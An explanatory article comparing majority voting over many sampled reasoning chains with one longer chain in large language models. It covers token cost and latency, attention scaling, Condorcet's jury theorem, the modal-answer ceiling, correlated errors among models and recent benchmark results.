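# Majority voting over many reasoning chains versus one longer chain of reasoning

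## Two ways to spend more computation on one question

Majority voting and longer reasoning are two ways to get a better answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, by using more computation. In majority voting, the operator runs the model many times on the same question and takes the most common answer. With longer reasoning, the model works through one longer chain of reasoning and answers once. Both methods leave the model unchanged and add computation only when it is used, which engineers call inference. Researchers compare the two mostly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, but the comparison also bears on moral questions, which have no answer key.

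### Tokens, chains and samples

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It usually picks at random according to the probabilities, and one different word near the start can change the rest of the text. If it always picked the most probable token, repeated runs would be nearly identical. Each independent run is called a sample.

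The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists inconsistent outputs on identical inputs as a weakness of current systems. Majority voting depends on this variation, since the operator would learn no more from forty identical runs than from one.

A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect of writing one with a school problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answers directly gives 27, while a model that first writes the steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, answers correctly.

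Longer text means more computation, but the benefit of a reasoning chain seems to come from written steps that the answer can then draw on. Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens alone would help by having models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed before answering. Scores were about the same as with no chain at all, and they were also about the same when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer.

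Suppose a chain for the apple problem takes about 40 tokens and the operator allows 200. Parallel sampling uses them on five separate chains. Three might end in 9, one in 27, and one in 3 because it stops before adding the new apples, so the vote returns 9. Serial reasoning uses all 200 on one chain, in which each step can build on the earlier ones. That chain might reach 9 and then check it by working backwards. Taking away the 6 bought apples and putting back the 20 used ones gives 23, the original total. If the chain had first reached 27, the same check would give 41 instead of 23, which would be a reason to start over.

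The two methods can fail in different ways. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a single chain can recover from an early misconception only by revising itself, because there is no alternative chain. Parallel chains provide alternatives, but they don't share information, so a useful discovery in one cannot help another. The final answer is chosen from their results only after all the chains have finished.

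A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then finds a justification for each line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares how well each fits the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. A single chain can therefore compare several candidate answers, but unlike separate chains in majority voting, it generates later candidates with the earlier ones already in its context.

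### What the extra computation costs

The simplest measure of computation is the total number of tokens. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) defines a token budget by the number of chains and their maximum length. It calls raising the number of chains parallel scaling and raising their maximum length sequential scaling. Hariri and colleagues warn that a token budget is an incomplete measure, because methods that use the same number of tokens can differ in their hardware requirements and in how they fail.

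Providers charge by the token, so cost closely tracks the number of tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. Users pay for the reasoning as well as the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, the company bills hidden reasoning tokens as output, and a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In one example from the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

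The two methods differ most visibly in wall-clock time, which is how long a person waits for the answer. Parallel chains can run at once on different chips, but the steps of a serial chain have to run in order, because the model cannot compute a token until it has computed the one before. The table is based on a budget of 64,000 output tokens, a constant writing speed of 100 tokens a second, and enough chips to run every chain at the same time.

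| | 64 chains of 1,000 tokens | One chain of 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Price at $40 per million | $2.56 | $2.56 |
| Waiting time | 10 seconds | about 11 minutes |
| Look-backs at earlier tokens | about 32 million | about 2 billion |

The last row follows from attention, the mechanism in today's models through which each new token draws on all the tokens before it. As *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes, the software stores a record of past tokens, the key-value cache, so that it need not process them again at every step. The model must still read that record, which grows with every token, so the ten-thousandth token takes more computation than the tenth, even though the customer pays the same for both. Over a whole chain, attention computation grows with the square of the length, so a chain S times as long needs about S² times as much, as *The Markovian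 Thinker* (2025) points out.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, put this into a formula. Leaving aside the length of the question, the cost of N chains of L tokens each is roughly

cost ≈ 2PNL + (r + I)DNL²

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model; D is the size of the stored record per token; and r and I are constants that depend on the model's attention design and on the hardware. The first term is the ordinary work of running the model, which depends only on the total number of tokens, NL. The second is the work of attention, including moving data between chip and memory. For a fixed total, the second term grows in proportion to the length of each chain, which is why the single long chain in the table needs 64 times as many look-backs. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much work as the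 first term once a chain passes 4,096 tokens.

That estimate holds for standard attention on a busy server, and both papers propose ways to avoid the steep growth. Sadhukhan and colleagues have the model attend to only a selection of the earlier tokens, while *The Markovian Thinker* breaks the chain into chunks and keeps the stored record only for the current chunk. The growth thus comes from the usual design, and a different design could greatly reduce the computation that long chains need.

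Parallel chains have another advantage on a lightly loaded machine. The chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory each time it adds a token to a single chain. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) works through a case in which the parameters take up 64 gigabytes. An additional parallel chain can share that reading with the chains already running, and adds only a quarter of a gigabyte for the stored record of 1,024 tokens. Large providers already share each reading among many customers' requests, so most of this saving is available only to people who run a model for themselves.

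Paying more can shorten the wait for a long chain, but only up to a point. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price, which could cut the eleven minutes in the table to a little over four. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows why there is a limit. Splitting a model over more chips reduces the time each chip spends reading and calculating, but increases the time the chips spend exchanging results. Beyond a certain number of chips, the added exchange time exceeds the time saved, so there is a minimum time per token at any price. Short chains can run in parallel, so a customer with enough chips could run 6,400 of them in the ten seconds that 64 would take.

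### From prompts to reasoning models

Both methods took their present form in 2022, at Google. Wei and colleagues showed a model with 540 billion parameters eight worked examples and reached a record score on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Smaller models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and gained nothing from the technique at the time. Later that year, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains and returned the most common final answer. This method, which they named self-consistency, raised the same large model's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to make better use of its chain. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy kept rising as o1 reasoned for longer. On that year's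 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with a single sample and 83% with a vote over 64 samples, so voting still improved accuracy when the chains were long. Models trained to write long chains have since become the norm. Switching on extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, multiplied its output tokens by 10 to 20, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. OpenAI now lets developers set how much effort a model should put into each request.

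Before this shift, progress had come largely from bigger training runs, which the developer paid for once. Someone has to pay for the computation used to answer each question, and the amount can vary from question to question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of spending a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and only the normal amount on a more intuitive one. Someone then has to decide which questions should get more computation and how to use it.

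### Why the choice matters for ethics

Some philosophers would put humanity's largest moral questions high on that list. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* proposes a long reflection: once humanity is safe from catastrophes that would destroy its future, it should take its time to work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Settling other star systems is the standard example. The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* defends the idea by noting that people who had set out for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them. Ord has said he never meant the proposal to be exact, and the essay accepts that nobody will freeze progress for a thousand years. It suggests this may not matter, because reflection with the help of AI might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

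How much AI can shorten the time moral thinking takes depends partly on whether that thinking divides into independent pieces. If it does, more chips mean a shorter wait. If each insight has to build on the last, the minimum time per token limits the speed. Even then, time for serial thought may not run out, since one unbroken chain at 100 tokens a second would run to about three billion tokens in a year, the length of more than 20,000 books. It is much less clear that a chain of that length would reach a better conclusion than a chain of a few pages.

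Mathematics offers only partial guidance for moral philosophy. According to Forethought's essay, extra computation at the moment of use helps most where people can objectively verify the solution. The essay also gives two signs that a task will benefit: humans need methodical reasoning for it, and it usually takes them a long time. Moral philosophy shows both signs but lacks objective verification. Anyone can confirm the answer to the apple problem by counting, so a researcher can find out whether five short chains or one long one reaches it more often. Nobody can score a moral verdict, a model's final judgment that an act is permissible or wrong, in the same way.

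A patient with a serious infection refuses to tell a partner who is at risk. An operator could ask a model a thousand times whether the patient's doctor may break confidence and warn the partner, and get yes 700 times. For the same number of tokens, the operator could have the model consider the case once, at a thousand times the length. In this second procedure, called serial reflection, the model proposes a principle about confidentiality, tries it on other cases, and revises either the principle or its judgment about the case when the principle gives an unacceptable result. The 700 votes show what the model tends to say, while the long chain ends in a view that has survived the model's own objections. Neither obviously makes the answer right. Is the computation better spent on many verdicts or on deeper thought?

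## How voting over sampled chains works

### From a question to a counted answer

Wang and colleagues illustrate self-consistency with a question about a cyclist who stops twice on a 60-mile trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model has to work out the distance between the stops. They put a few worked examples before the question, each ending with "The answer is" and a result, so that the model would set out its reasoning in the same way. When the model always chose the most probable token, it subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. They then ran the same prompt many times with random sampling. One chain subtracted both stretches from the total (60 − 20 − 15 = 25). Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

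A small program called a parser then reads the final answer off each chain. For arithmetic, it takes the first number after "The answer is". The reasoning plays no further part, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess count the same. A chain without a readable answer casts no vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, still apply that rule to votes over 16 responses from current reasoning models. The software counts the remaining answers and returns the most common one. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, write the rule as

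â = arg max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[a<sub>i</sub> = a]

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the answer from chain i, and the bracket is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a, and â is the answer with the most votes.

Votes can be counted only if the software can match equivalent answers. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two essays on medical confidentiality will almost never have the same wording. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, though they suggest extending it to free text with some measure of whether two answers agree. For a moral question, the simplest solution is to make each chain end in a short verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong".

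### What the count estimates

The model could reach 25 by many different chains. Its total probability of answering 25 is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. For a question q, an answer a and a chain of reasoning r,

P(a | q) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r, a | q)

Statisticians call this marginalising over r. Nobody can compute the sum directly because there are too many possible chains. Sampling draws each chain with its own probability, so the share of samples that end in 25 estimates the sum. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats self-consistency as a Monte Carlo estimator, which approximates a quantity using random draws.

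The answer with the highest total probability can differ from the one reached by the most likely chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most likely chain for the cycling problem has a probability of 10% and ends in 40, while twelve other chains have 4% each and all end in 25. A search for the most likely chain returns 40, but a vote favours 25, which has a total probability of 48%. More likely chains already appear more often among the samples, so there is little need to give them extra weight. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the chain's probability, adjusted for length, their largest model scored 74.1% on the school problems of GSM8K, compared with 74.4% when they simply counted votes.

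An estimate from a few samples is rough. According to *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the estimated share of an answer with true probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n after n samples. For an answer with a true share of 40%, the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 15 percentage points with 10 samples and 8 with 40, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Much of this error doesn't affect the result of the vote, which depends only on the order of the answers, not their exact shares. A handful of samples will usually put the most likely answer first if it is far ahead, but it can take hundreds if the top answers are close.

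Some methods save computation by adjusting the number of samples for each question. The method in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Feng, Alonso and colleagues, needs on average 6.8 times fewer samples than the methods they compare it against. More sampling brings the vote closer to the modal answer, the one the model would give most often if sampled without limit, whether or not that answer is correct.

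### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and that the voters are independent, so one voter being right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with every increase in the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty as the group grows.

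Going from one voter to three shows why. If p is 0.6, adding two voters changes the outcome only when both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong first vote with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and reverse a correct one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The probability that the group is right therefore rises by 0.048, to 0.648. The same comparison applies at any size, because two extra votes can change the outcome only when the sides are one vote apart. Corrections are more likely than reversals when p is above one half and less likely when it is below.

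| Number of votes | Majority correct, accuracy 0.6 | Majority correct, accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 51 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The right-hand column mirrors the middle one because a voter who is right 40% of the time is wrong 60% of the time. A large group of such voters is therefore almost certain to choose the wrong answer. When accuracy is close to one half, adding voters changes the result slowly. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that, at an accuracy of 0.51, the probability of a correct majority is 0.58 with 101 votes and only 0.74 with 1,001.

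The tally alone cannot show which column applies. Later work that Goodin co-wrote points out that a 60-to-40 split in a large electorate is consistent with an average accuracy of either 0.6 or 0.4. The same is true of the 700 yes votes out of 1,000 on whether the doctor may warn the patient's partner. The model is right about 70% of the time on this question if yes is correct, and about 30% if no is correct. More samples would give a more precise estimate of the share of yes votes, but would not show which answer is correct.

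For human voters, the assumption of independence is the obvious weak point. Jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that taking such common causes as given can restore independence, but makes it harder to assume that voters are better than chance. Given the same misleading testimony, jurors may well be independent of one another and still mostly wrong.

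Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the dependence between a language model's attempts at the same problem and found it close to zero, so the samples are much like Condorcet's independent jurors. But the chains all share the same training and question wording. If either misleads the model, it affects every sample, and accuracy on that question can fall below one half. The p in Condorcet's theorem is therefore the model's accuracy on a single question, so an average of 60% over a whole exam doesn't mean that 101 votes per question will give 98% accuracy.

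### Why more possible answers make voting easier

Users of self-consistency usually call it majority voting, but it takes a plurality, which means the most common answer wins even with less than half the votes. Because most mathematics problems have far more than two possible answers, the correct answer can win even when most chains are wrong.

List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality votes over any number of options. They kept the independence assumption, but instead of requiring each voter to be right more than half the time, they required only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. With k options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, any accuracy above 1/k is enough, which for ten options means just over 10%. The correct option is then the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as votes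 are added.

The first two rows of the next table use their figures, and the third applies Condorcet's arithmetic to a yes-or-no question. Each entry is the chance that the correct answer wins outright.

| How the model's answers divide | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 35%; wrong 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 51% | 88% | 97% |
| Correct 40%; wrong 35%, 25% | 41% | 61% | 69% |
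| Correct 35%; wrong 65% | 15% | 1% | 0.1% |

If a model is right only 35% of the time but its errors are scattered over four wrong answers, a vote over 101 samples almost always picks the right answer. With the same accuracy on a yes-or-no question, the vote almost always picks the wrong answer, because every error is a vote for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes only the first case, for a model with 30% accuracy.

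The model is right more often in the second row than in the first, but the vote does worse. One wrong answer gets 35% of the samples, so the correct answer leads by only 5 points instead of 15. How well voting works therefore depends heavily on the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy alone.

Wang and colleagues based their case for voting on the hypothesis that correct chains, however different, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where a slip can happen at any step and different slips tend to produce different numbers. It is less plausible when a question contains a trap. A chain that overlooks the last stretch of the cycling trip will get 40, and if enough chains do so, 40 will receive the most votes. Whether wrong answers scatter thus depends on the question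 as well as on the number of possible answers.

### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four language models with between 20 billion and 540 billion parameters, including two versions of GPT-3. The questions covered arithmetic, common sense and simple puzzles with letters and coins. Each score is an average over ten runs, with a vote over 40 chains in each run. The researchers compared these scores with those from a single chain built from the most probable token at each step.

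Voting raised nearly every score. The newer version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0% on GSM8K, a gain of 17.9 percentage points, which matched the largest model's gain. On AQuA, which consists of multiple-choice algebra problems, it gained 12.2 points. The smallest model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, probably because it seldom gives the correct answer often enough for that answer to win the vote.

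Voting helped less on yes-or-no questions. It added 1.6 to 6.4 points on StrategyQA, a test made up of such questions, compared with 3.2 to 17.9 points on GSM8K, and every model gained more on GSM8K. The jury arithmetic predicts this difference, but the result is weak evidence for it because the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

The researchers also tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 chains. Accuracy kept rising but in most cases levelled off early, so they recommended starting with 5 or 10 chains to get most of the benefit with modest computation. On AQuA, the smallest model scored 19.7% with one random chain, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with 40. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the same model scored 9.5% with one chain, 12.3% with ten and 15.0% with 40, so about half of the gain came after the tenth chain. One random chain also did worse than the single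 chain of most probable tokens, which scored 23.6% on AQuA, so the first few votes have to make up for the accuracy lost by sampling at random.

Other experiments tested how much the variety of the chains matters. The researchers put the worked examples in 40 different orders and took a vote over the 40 resulting answers, with no randomness in the choice of words. This raised one model's GSM8K score from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 random samples from a single prompt raised it to 27.7%. Voting also helped less when the model wrote bare equations instead of sentences, adding only 1.5 points. The researchers attribute this to the shortness of these chains, which leaves the model little room to take different routes. On GSM8K, the winning answer was also more likely to be correct when a larger share of the samples agreed with it, so a narrow win can be a sign that the answer may be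 wrong.

Models have improved so much since then that voting can add little on older tests. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems with one chain and 99.6% with 15. Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of strictly counting votes, but no method could have gained more than two percentage points over one chain.

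OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of these two open reasoning models, scores 92.5% on the 2025 AIME, a math contest, at its highest effort setting. In a separate evaluation, *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports 97.0% for the same model with a plain majority vote over 512 samples per problem. The exam has 30 problems, so if the two figures are comparable, voting solves only slightly more than one extra problem.

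## Where voting stops helping

### The modal answer sets the limit

With enough samples, chance hardly matters and the vote returns the model's modal answer. Further samples only make that answer's win more secure.

Whether that helps depends on the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers the question about the cyclist's two stops with 25, the correct distance, in 50% of samples, 40 in 30% and 45 in 20%. The model is then asked for the average speed of a cyclist who rides to a town at 10 miles per hour and returns by the same road at 15. The correct answer is 12 miles per hour, because on a 30-mile road the ride out takes three hours and the ride back takes two, so the cyclist covers 60 miles in five hours. It is easy to average the two speeds instead and get 12.5. Suppose the model answers 12.5 in 50% of samples, 12 in 30% and 13 in 20%. The samples split in the same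 proportions on both questions, but the correct answer is the most common one for the two stops and only the second most common for the average speed.

| Samples | Two stops: vote correct | Average speed: vote correct | Average speed: at least one sample correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 61% | 26% | 83% |
| 25 | 86% | 12% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | almost 100% |

The table assumes that the software breaks ties at random. On the average-speed question, adding samples makes the vote less likely to be correct, even though it makes at least one correct sample nearly certain. If each sample is correct with probability p, all n samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Coverage is the share of questions in a set on which at least one sample is correct, and adding samples never lowers it.

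Now take an exam with 70 questions like the two stops and 30 like the average speed. One sample per question scores 44% on average. A vote over 5 samples scores 51%, over 25 samples 64%, and over 100 samples just under 70%. No number of samples will take the expected score above 70%, because the vote ends up right on the first 70 questions and wrong on the other 30. Bay and Yearick prove the general result, assuming that each question has a single most probable answer:

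accuracy of the vote → share of questions whose modal answer is correct, as n → ∞

The modal ceiling is the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct. It does not depend on the number of samples, so only a change in the model's probabilities can raise it.

Making the chains more varied can change how likely each answer is, which can help or hurt a majority vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains why variety improves coverage, the chance that at least one chain is correct, more reliably than it improves voting. A wider spread of answers can raise coverage, but a large vote improves only if the correct answer becomes the most common one, and it gets worse if the correct answer stops being the most common.

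### How quickly the vote settles

The speed depends on how far the modal answer leads the runner-up, as *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows in its proof that the vote converges. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a simple bound. With M possible answers and a lead of at least θ over each rival, the chance that the leading answer fails to win a vote over n samples is at most

(M − 1) e<sup>−nθ²/2</sup>

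For three answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, the bound on the chance of failure falls to 0.5% with 300 samples. The bound is conservative, since in the table above the chance of failure is already down to about 1% with 100 samples.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives a rougher estimate that about 4/θ² samples should be enough to identify the leading answer with 95% confidence, where θ is the size of its lead. That is 100 samples for a lead of 20 percentage points (θ = 0.2), 1,600 for 5 points and 40,000 for one point. A test score can therefore rise quickly while questions with a clear leading answer are decided, then barely move once only close votes remain. The correct answer leads in some of these votes and trails in others, so the gains and losses from more samples partly cancel.

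In the same 2022 study, voting levelled off early while coverage kept improving. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude, but majority voting plateaued beyond several hundred samples, as quoted by Bay and Yearick.

Accuracy can even rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern and traced it to tests that mix easy and hard questions. Consider a hypothetical yes-or-no exam on which the model is right 80% of the time on each question in the easy half and 45% of the time on each question in the hard half. One sample per question scores 62.5%. A vote over 11 samples scores 68%, because accuracy rises to nearly 100% on the easy half and falls only to 37%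 on the hard half. With more samples, the easy half can barely improve, while the hard half keeps getting worse. The score drops to 62% with 51 samples, slightly below the score for a single sample, then to 58% with 101, and it approaches 50% as the number grows.

A practical response is to stop sampling early. *Best-of-∞* (2025) aims to match the result of a vote over unlimited samples, and it samples each question only until there is strong evidence that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often. This saves computation on questions where one answer clearly leads. It does not help with the average-speed question, because sampling would stop once there was strong evidence that the model's most common answer was 12.5, which is wrong.

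### Coverage and selection in real samples

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting in samples that other researchers had released. The GSM8K samples come from Brown and colleagues. The MATH-500 samples, 256 per problem, come from a Hugging Face project on test-time computation. MATH-500 is the standard set of 500 problems that Loo also used.

| Model and test | One sample | Vote levels off at | Coverage |
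|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% with 10,000 samples |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% with 10,000 samples |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% with 256 samples |

Voting accuracy on MATH-500 leveled off by about 64 samples. On 43% of the problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once, but the vote returned a different one. The models tested are all older, and all but the 70-billion-parameter one are small. For that larger model, this gap is only three points on GSM8K.

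The MATH-500 samples also confirm that an answer can win the vote without a majority. The small model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its attempts, but voting gave the right answer on 45%.

Coverage measures what a system could achieve if something could recognise the correct sample. A proof checker or a good test suite can sometimes do this. Without such a verifier, the system has to select one answer from the samples.

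High coverage can also overstate what a model understands. A sample counts as correct if its final answer is right, so a model that makes 10,000 attempts at a school problem whose answer is a small whole number could easily get it right by luck. The problem is worse on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options would reach 99% coverage in 16 attempts.

In a more recent comparison, Ma and Zhang gave three open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, 150 questions from 2025 and 2026 mathematics competitions, where guessing is harder. The vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the responses in only 43% of cases, so even perfect selection would have left most of the errors.

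They also tested whether further sampling would help, by drawing eight more responses and replacing the original answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. This seldom changed anything when the threshold was five or six out of eight, and never did when it was seven or eight. At a threshold of five, the new responses usually confirmed the original answer, and when that answer was wrong, they most often failed to agree on any answer.

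### Voters who share a cause of error

With enough samples from one model, majority voting settles on the model's most likely answer, so further samples don't help if that answer is wrong. Voting among different models or people is also limited if something can mislead many of them at once, as a lying witness can mislead a whole jury.

Aksu describes such a panel with a shared factor S, which stands for everything the voters have in common in a given case. Once S is fixed, the voters are independent, and each is right with probability p(S). In a very large panel, the majority is right when p(S) is above one half and wrong when it is below. As the panel grows, its error rate therefore approaches

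P(p(S) < ½)

which is how often the shared factor makes the typical voter more likely wrong than right. If it never does, shared influences slow the panel down but do not stop it from reaching the right answer. If it does so in one case out of ten, the panel's error rate cannot fall below about 10%, however many similar members join.

People often describe correlated voters with another quantity, the effective sample size:

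effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is. It is 0 if voters succeed independently of each other, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With ρ = 0.1, a panel of 1,000 has an effective size of about 9.9, and no panel's effective size can exceed 1/ρ, or 10. The formula comes from survey research, where several people from one household provide less information than the same number of strangers.

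The effective size measures the precision of an average. With ρ = 0.1, the share of the 1,000 voters who are right varies from case to case about as much as it would with ten independent voters, but the panel's majority may not be right as often as a majority of those ten would be.

Two panels with the same average accuracy and correlation can get very different results from majority voting. In this invented example, members of both panels are right 70% of the time on average. In the first panel, each member is 55% accurate in half of the cases and 85% accurate in the other half. In the second, each member is 77.5% accurate in four cases out of five, but only 40% accurate in the fifth, where something misleads them all. The correlation is about 0.107 in both panels, so neither can have an effective size above about nine. But with enough members, the first panel is almost always right, while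 the second is wrong in one case out of five.

For yes-or-no questions, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives the highest and lowest vote accuracy possible for a given average accuracy and correlation. By its formulas, an unlimited vote with the average accuracy and correlation that these two panels share could be anywhere from 64% to 100% accurate.

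The formula for effective sample size would be just as misleading for repeated samples from one model. Bay and Yearick estimate a correlation of 0.0007 between attempts at the same MATH-500 problem, which makes 256 samples equivalent to about 217 independent ones, but the accuracy of the majority vote still levelled off at 45%.

Correlation matters far more when a researcher uses repeated samples to estimate a model's average score on a test. Samples on one question share its difficulty, so they tend to be right or wrong together. In the samples from Brown and colleagues, this correlation is between 0.4 and 0.6. Bay and Yearick calculate that 10,000 attempts at each problem estimate the average score about as precisely as two independent observations per problem would. A researcher who wants a more precise average should add questions.

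Different language models share some errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studies nine models that judged the same set of about 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Voting cannot correct any of those 51 items, whatever share of the panel must agree.

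*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on multiple-choice questions. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models alone probably don't explain the result, since 15 independent voters who were each right only 75% of the time would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time.

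A panel that checks work can require more or fewer approvals than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models and uses the fitted model to choose how many approvals to require. The best threshold depends on whether a false approval or a false rejection is worse, and on how strongly the language models' errors are correlated. A stricter threshold can catch bad work that misleads most of the panel, but not bad work that misleads every member.

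### What recent tests show

Most published studies cover models from 2025 and early 2026, which newer models have since overtaken. Even these older models made few errors on many standard tests, so voting could correct little. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. With one response per question, the five strongest scored between 97.2% and 98.8%. GPT-5 had the top score and could have gained at most 1.2 points. Voting over five responses had no meaningful effect.

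Loo found small gains for a weaker model too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved by 1.6 points on MATH-500 with 20 chains, and by 0.4 points on questions that require facts from several documents. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly after 15 chains.

Reasoning training might also weaken voting by making wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off. Both settings use the same parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing a long chain. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem on five tests and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 30% to 49%.

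Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which this matters. The average share of problems with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 37% to 14%. Across a wider group of eight models, eight votes added 1.1 points on MATH-500 for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. Voting removed about a quarter of single-sample errors in both groups, so reasoning models gained less on this test mainly because they had fewer errors to remove.

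Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reports more uneven results on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

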